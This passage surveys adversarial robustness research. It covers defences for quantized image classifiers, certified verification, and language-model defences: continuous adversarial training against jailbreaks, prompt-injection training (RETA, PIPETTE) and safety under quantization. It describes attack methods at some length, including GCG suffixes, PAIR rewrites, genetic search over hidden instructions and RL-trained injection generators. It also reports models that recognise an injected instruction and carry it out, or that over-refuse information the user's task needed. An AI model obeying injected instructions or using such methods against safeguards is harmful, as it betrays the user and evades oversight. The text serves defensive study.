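Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, tried to use quantization for defence as well as compression. They found that adversarial examples made for a network at one precision often failed against the same network at another, even after adversarial training. Their defence, random precision switch, therefore picks a bit width between 4 and 16 at random for each input, so an attacker cannot know which one will be used.

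During training, the method also picks a bit width at random for each batch, runs seven PGD steps against the network at that precision, and updates the weights. All precisions share one set of weights, but each has its own batch normalization statistics, the averages used to rescale a layer's outputs. Fu and colleagues keep these separate partly to make attacks transfer even less well between precisions.

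The table compares their defence with ordinary PGD training at full precision, using a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Full precision | Random precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.02% | 82.16% | 0.1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.17% | 65.15% | 14.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 57.88% | 71.44% | 13.6 |
| Bandits (uses no gradients) | 59.75% | 71.75% | 12.0 |
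| PGD averaged over all precisions | 51.17% | 60.14% | 9.0 |
| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% | 7.4 |

In most of these tests the attacker also picked a precision at random. The exception is the averaged attack, which Fu and colleagues designed to test their own defence. It uses the network's average output across all the candidate precisions, much as EOT averages over a defence's random choices. It removed about a third of the defence's gain under PGD, and using 100 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, the defence scored 37.58% under the averaged attack, compared with 27.97% for the full-precision network under PGD.

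Fu and colleagues did test an attacker who averages, but that attacker was weaker than it should have been, since AutoAttack did more damage despite not being designed for this defence. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered accuracy under Bandits by 13.7 points at full precision but by only 1.2 with random switching. The small drop with random switching more likely means that the attack stalled, although Fu and colleagues take the Bandits results as evidence against gradient masking.

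Averaging can fail even when the attacker computes the average exactly. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved this for defences that choose at random among linear classifiers. Suppose a coin toss decides between two classifiers, one with weights (3, −1) and the other with weights (−1, 3), and both give an input a correct score of +0.3. Each input value may change by 0.1. These attacks have very different effects:

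| Attack | Change to the two inputs | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First classifier only | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The averaged attack fools neither classifier, so the defence appears perfectly robust on this input. Attacking only the first classifier makes the defence fail half the time. Averaging cancels more of the attack when the classifiers' gradients differ more. A defence can therefore look more robust just because its designers trained its classifiers to have different gradients.

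Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, adjusting the perturbation to fool each one and keeping the change only if the defence's average accuracy does not rise. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a defence that chooses at random between two networks. This defence had appeared about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network, but under the new attack it was less robust.

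That result may not carry over to random precision switching, because its precisions share their weights and are probably more alike than separate networks. But Fu and colleagues trained the precisions to resist each other's adversarial examples, and averaging is least reliable in that situation. Their averaged attack combines the network's outputs, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes this general kind of attack as stronger than one that averages the losses. The averaged attack can still miss perturbations that fool only some of the precisions, so the 7.4-point gain under AutoAttack is best read as an upper limit.

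Choosing the bit width at random also helps less when the attacker can try again. If an altered image fools the network at 4 of the 13 bit widths, a single attempt has a 31% chance of success, but an attacker who can submit the image five times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

The defence does have a practical advantage, since running at lower precision saves energy. Fu and colleagues designed a chip for it that was up to 7.58 times as energy-efficient as an earlier variable-precision design. A device can also use only lower bit widths when its battery is low, though this reduces robustness somewhat.

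### MeanSparse

Amini and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added a kind of partial rounding to networks that had already had adversarial training. Their operator works on the features inside the network. For each one, it uses the average value μ and a threshold T:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and a otherwise

Here a is the feature's current value, and T is a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. With μ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, for example, values of 0.45 and 0.58 both become 0.5, while 0.7 stays as it is. A coarse quantizer would similarly round values near one of its levels to that level. The idea is that small variations around the average matter little for recognising the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

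The operator can be applied without retraining the network. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to the 75.28% mentioned earlier, a record at the time, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.08 points.

Inside the zone around the average, the output is constant and its gradient is zero, so an attacker has no direction to follow there. Amini and colleagues ran black-box and adaptive attacks on a ResNet-18, but they do not describe a BPDA attack, which would replace the operator with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. RobustBench gives the results of such attacks for three networks, without naming who ran them:

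| Dataset | Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | BPDA, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse left the network slightly less robust. The apparent improvement came from obstructing AutoAttack's gradients. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, but it was evidently too weak to find the adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed. RobustBench tries to discourage defences that do well only against AutoAttack by inviting outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks.

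The arithmetic of rounding suggests that the operator does so little because it removes some changes but enlarges others. With μ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, raising a feature from 0.55 to 0.58 has no effect, but raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.61. As with ordinary rounding, these effects cancel on average for evenly spread values. Features that cluster around their mean should benefit, but only slightly. If they follow a bell curve and T is 0.2 standard deviations, about 16% of them lie in the flat zone, where small changes have no effect, yet the average response to a small push falls by only 0.2% because the jumps at the edges offset nearly all of the reduction.

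### Proofs that survive rounding

No attack can overturn a proof of robustness, or certificate, but the proof covers only the network that the verifier analysed. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so the proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

Even ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can invalidate such a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) searched for inputs that a verifier had wrongly declared safe and found adversarial examples for them within the certified budget. The rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when the worst-case score is extremely close to the decision boundary.

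Quantization makes the errors much larger. Suppose the linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05 gives an image a score of 5. An attack with ε = 0.1 can lower the score by at most 3.92, so a verifier can prove that it stays at or above 1.08. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changes each by up to 0.002, which could in principle lower the score by another 1.54 and make it negative. In practice, most of the rounding errors would cancel, and the typical change would be nearer 0.03. But a proof has to cover the worst case, so the original certificate doesn't prove that the 8-bit network's score stays positive.

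This is easy to solve for this classifier by rounding the weights first and then repeating the proof. Rounded activations are harder to handle because they change with the input. A ReLU, the most common activation function, has two cases, since it outputs either zero or its input, whereas a 4-bit activation has 16 possible values. Ten ReLUs therefore have at most 1,024 combinations of cases, while ten 4-bit activations have about a trillion combinations.

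*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proved a formal version of this difficulty. Verifying an idealized real-valued network is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, in this case an input that violates the property. Verifying a quantized network exactly is PSPACE-hard when the property is stated in terms of bits. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-hard problems to be harder than those in NP. The result concerns the worst case, and shortcuts still help in practice. The three in this paper made verification up to about a thousand times faster than earlier methods.

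Interval bounds give up some precision to avoid following every possible input. The verifier keeps only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. Its lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.

Rounding fits into this scheme easily because it never reverses the order of two numbers. If the levels are 0.25 apart, the lower limit of 0.4 becomes 0.5 and the upper limit stays at 1.0, so every rounded output must lie between those two values. The verifier carries the limits through all the layers in this way. If the correct class's lowest final score is above every other class's highest, no allowed perturbation can change the quantized network's prediction.

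Interval bounds are weak because they don't account for dependencies between units' values. If two units always hold the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic shows only that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the bounds for an ordinary deep network soon become too wide to prove anything.

Training can keep interval bounds narrow. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2023) compute the bounds with rounding included and train the network to classify correctly even in the worst case the bounds allow. This resembles adversarial training, but PGD can underestimate the worst-case loss, while interval bounds can only overestimate it. If the network classifies an input correctly in the worst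 case the bounds allow, this proves that none of the perturbations they cover can cause an error on that input. Lechner and colleagues also developed a verifier for the finished network that runs entirely on graphics processors and is guaranteed to reach a correct answer eventually.

Networks trained for provable robustness are usually less accurate, even without quantization. RobustBench lists a full-precision network from 2020, trained with a method based on interval bounds, that has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true robust accuracy. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, less than half the figure for the best adversarially trained networks.

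## Do the findings hold for language models?

Language models show much the same pattern as image classifiers. Adversarial training makes them harder to attack but can make them less useful, and attackers still find new attacks that work. Quantization changes their behaviour slightly, for better or worse, and does not reliably protect them.

### What changes with text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace, remove or add tokens, but can't change one by a small amount the way they can change a pixel by 8/255. PGD therefore doesn't work directly on the text, and the attacker has to search among possible edits instead.

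Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a paragraph may leave the original request intact. They usually limit the attacker's effort instead, for example by capping the number of attempts.

The failures are different too. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants a harmful answer that the model's safety training should prevent. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone has hidden an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads while doing the user's task. The model should refuse a jailbreak, but under prompt injection it should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task, so refusing would still fail the user.

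### Adversarial training on embeddings

Mazeika and colleagues trained language models on real jailbreak prompts, but finding those prompts required a slow search. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and colleagues, 2024) avoided the search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first looks up for each token. PGD can change these numbers by tiny amounts, even if the result matches no real token.

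The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), has the same min-max form as adversarial training for images. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the loss as

−α · log( p(safe answer | e + δ) / p(harmful answer | e + δ) ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

Here e holds the embeddings of a harmful request, and δ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely. δ may move each token's embedding by an L2 distance of at most ε. The second term keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts.

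If α is 0.5 and the harmful answer is four times as likely as the safe one under attack, the first term is 0.69. If training makes the safe answer four times as likely instead, the term falls to −0.69, and it can keep falling without limit. Fu and Wang therefore cut the loss off at a threshold, so that training for safety doesn't make everything else worse.

Fu and Wang trained six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and training took 6 to 16 minutes per model. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string to the prompt, got a harmful answer. Usefulness is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers over those of an older reference model, adjusted for length. ER-CAT is their own variant.

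| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
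| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

On average, CAT cut the GCG attack's success rate from 54% to 14%, but the models' usefulness fell from 83% to 47%. Mistral-7B became nearly useless by this measure. This trade-off is much worse than the current one for image classifiers.

It isn't obvious why perturbing embeddings should protect against changes to the text itself. Fu and Wang studied this in a simplified linear transformer that learns a regression task from N examples in its prompt. The attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. They proved that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

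(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. A larger ε in training lowers this limit, and so does avoiding very large or very small singular values. But it is only an upper limit, for a toy model, and changing ε also changes the singular values that training produces, so it does not show that a larger ε makes a real language model safer.

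ER-CAT adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values. Fu and Wang say it gives a better balance of robustness and usefulness, but the results are mixed. Vicuna kept much more of its usefulness, but the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites the whole prompt, rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-3.1 lost another 16 points of usefulness with no clear gain. Fu and Wang also lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 for ER-CAT, so some of the retained usefulness may come from putting less weight on safety. Varying the weight of the new penalty had little consistent effect.

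Other successors change the training attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks and has a similar running time. The same paper cites evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against much longer ones. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) extends embedding attacks to models that accept images, and adds a second loss term on harmless questions about pictures to keep the model useful.

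### Training against hidden instructions

Defences against prompt injection, like defences for images, can look stronger than they are when tested only against fixed attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences on the model Qwen3-4B. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under attacks that revised the hidden instruction after each attempt.

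Their own defence, RETA, trains on attacks from a second language model:

1. The attacker model writes a hidden instruction for a practice task.
2. An undefended copy of the target attempts the task. If it obeys the instruction, the attack joins the training set.
3. Another language model summarizes the attack's strategy and scores, from 1 to 5, how well a dictionary of earlier strategies explains it.
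4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for success and for novelty. The novelty reward is 1 − (score − 1)/4, so a score of 2 earns 0.75 and a score of 5 earns nothing.

The same team's later system, PIPETTE, generates attacks in much the same way but rewards novelty only when the attack works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack generator's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks are for training. One earlier generator, PISmith, fooled Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the practice tasks, and another, RL-Hammer, on 33.39%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after the same training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 20.0% on PIPETTE's. PIPETTE also supplied more attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement, but the result resembles what happened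 in Go, where networks learned to beat particular versions of an attack and lost to others.

Both systems train the defended model to reason before it acts. The model has to identify anything in the retrieved text meant to redirect it and check that its next action follows from the user's request. RETA rewards the model for ignoring the hidden instruction, completing the user's task and reasoning in this way.

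PIPETTE adds a reward for individual tokens. During training, it compares how likely the model is to write each token when told to ignore the hidden instruction and when told to follow it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the raw reward is log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. Unlike a single score for the whole task, these rewards identify which parts of a long response went wrong.

Both systems trained on one set of tasks and faced new ones in testing:

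| System and model | Attack | Attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | Average of six | 32.1% → 2.92% | 61.9% → 60.8% |
| RETA, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six | 14.2% → 3.75% | 48.5% → 45.4% |
| PIPETTE, Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| PIPETTE, GPT-OSS-20B | Genetic search | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

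The small loss on normal tasks compares well with the results for CAT, but some of the loss in performance appears only under attack. Genetic search, the strongest attack in these tests, has a language model rewrite the hidden instruction up to 248 times, building on the most promising versions. With PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B completed 90.0% of users' tasks during genetic search, down from 97.5%.

The success rates are uncertain because each attack was tested on only 40 tasks. A rate of 5% is two tasks, and a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. In the PIPETTE tests, the model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to the defence. An attacker with a stronger model and a plan for getting around the reasoning step would probably succeed more often.

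RETA's advantage over its closest rival, Meta-SecAlign, also depends on the model. Against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier adversarially trained defence, 12.5% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-4B but only 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, or 12 of 240 compared with nine for RETA. Both models also completed slightly more normal tasks with Meta-SecAlign than with RETA. According to *Claudini* (2026), attack algorithms discovered by AI agents succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign.

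He and colleagues also examined RETA's remaining failures. Sometimes the model correctly described the hidden instruction as untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In other cases it was too cautious and rejected information that the user's task required.

### Quantized code models

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, compared quantized and full-precision versions of 12 code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They altered programming problems by capitalizing random letters, substituting synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, and measured how many more problems each model got wrong.

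The quantized version lost less accuracy in 65 of 126 comparisons and the full-precision version in 54, with no difference in the other seven. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantized models are often more robust. But if quantization made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. Many aren't, because they reuse the same problems with stricter checks.

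The comparison also doesn't account for the size of the difference. On one test set of 164 problems, if the original model stops solving two and the quantized one stops solving one, the quantized model counts as twice as robust. Smaller models tended to do better after quantization, while those above 7 billion parameters tended to do worse.

None of these changes came from an attacker looking for a weak point, so the study measures tolerance of awkward wording and provides little evidence about adversarial robustness. Fang and colleagues also found that quantized models were usually more robust to random noise in their weights, but that is a different problem from both.

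### Does safety training survive quantization?

Quantization could plausibly damage a language model's safety training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, argue that the error amplification Lin and colleagues measured in image classifiers can also cause a language model to give a harmful answer. *MOMAT* (2026) proposes that rounding blurs the internal distinctions a model needs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and calls the result "alignment collapse".

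Huang and colleagues' own measurements don't show a collapse. They gave ten harmful prompts to six small models and counted refusals:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

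No model changed by more than one prompt, and the total rose from 47 to 48. The Llama row isn't a real comparison, since the "full-precision" model was a 4-bit release that used the same amount of memory. Ten prompts are far too few to rule out a modest effect, but the results don't support the theory of amplification. Huang and colleagues partly blame quantization for Phi's poor results, although Phi refused even fewer prompts at full precision.

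In a larger test, *Jagged Robustness* (2026) did find that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B complied with harmful requests more often than the 16-bit version, by 8.22 percentage points, or about 35 of 426 prompts. An attack aimed at the difference between the two versions widened the gap to 13.62 points. With a cruder judge that looked only for refusal phrases, the gap under attack was 35.45 points, so the choice of judge can affect the result more than the precision does.

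This is one model, and the direction of the effect can vary. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness where coarser rounding does not. A developer therefore has to repeat the safety tests on the quantized model, because neither full-precision results nor a general theory of rounding can replace them.

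### Extra computation at answer time

A model can also spend more computation on each answer, usually by writing out its reasoning first. RETA's experiments suggest that this can help against prompt injection. When He and colleagues added reasoning to ordinary supervised training on attacks, the success rate of genetic search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%, and the share of normal tasks the model completed rose by five percentage points.

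Image attacks are harder to defend against than text attacks. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more resistant to many text attacks, but altered images still fooled one of the models 39% of the time at the highest setting, down from 46%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning can't help much if the attack has already corrupted what the model sees. McDonald, Lei and colleagues predicted that extra computation would help more after adversarial training.

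They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a lightly trained image encoder, and the third had adversarial training throughout. The first experiment used a PGD attack to make the model misdescribe an object. The defence was a sentence in the prompt that described the object correctly, with an instruction to trust the text over the image. Repeating the sentence made the model process more text. The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attack needed:

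| Adversarial training | Budget | No added sentence | Sentence repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Full | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack never fooled the fully trained model within 100 steps. The pattern fits the prediction, but the defence gives the model the right answer in words, which a real system couldn't do. Also, forcing an attacker who has the weights to take more steps only delays them.

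The second experiment is more realistic. McDonald and colleagues used 200 images that someone had altered to fool other models, and asked for a label with or without written reasoning:

| Adversarial training | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Full | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning added 6.5 points on altered images for the model without adversarial training and 11 points for the model with the full version, a difference of only nine images. More telling, both robust models gained about as much on altered images as on clean ones, while the ordinary model gained about half as much on altered images as on clean ones. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 points and 0.5 points on altered images, so size alone doesn't seem to solve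 the problem.

McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in a 20-billion-parameter model built for long reasoning. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens made the model significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially trained its image encoder. They don't recommend adversarial training for every model, because it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. They also note that longer reasoning can create new risks when a model reveals its reasoning or acts on its own.
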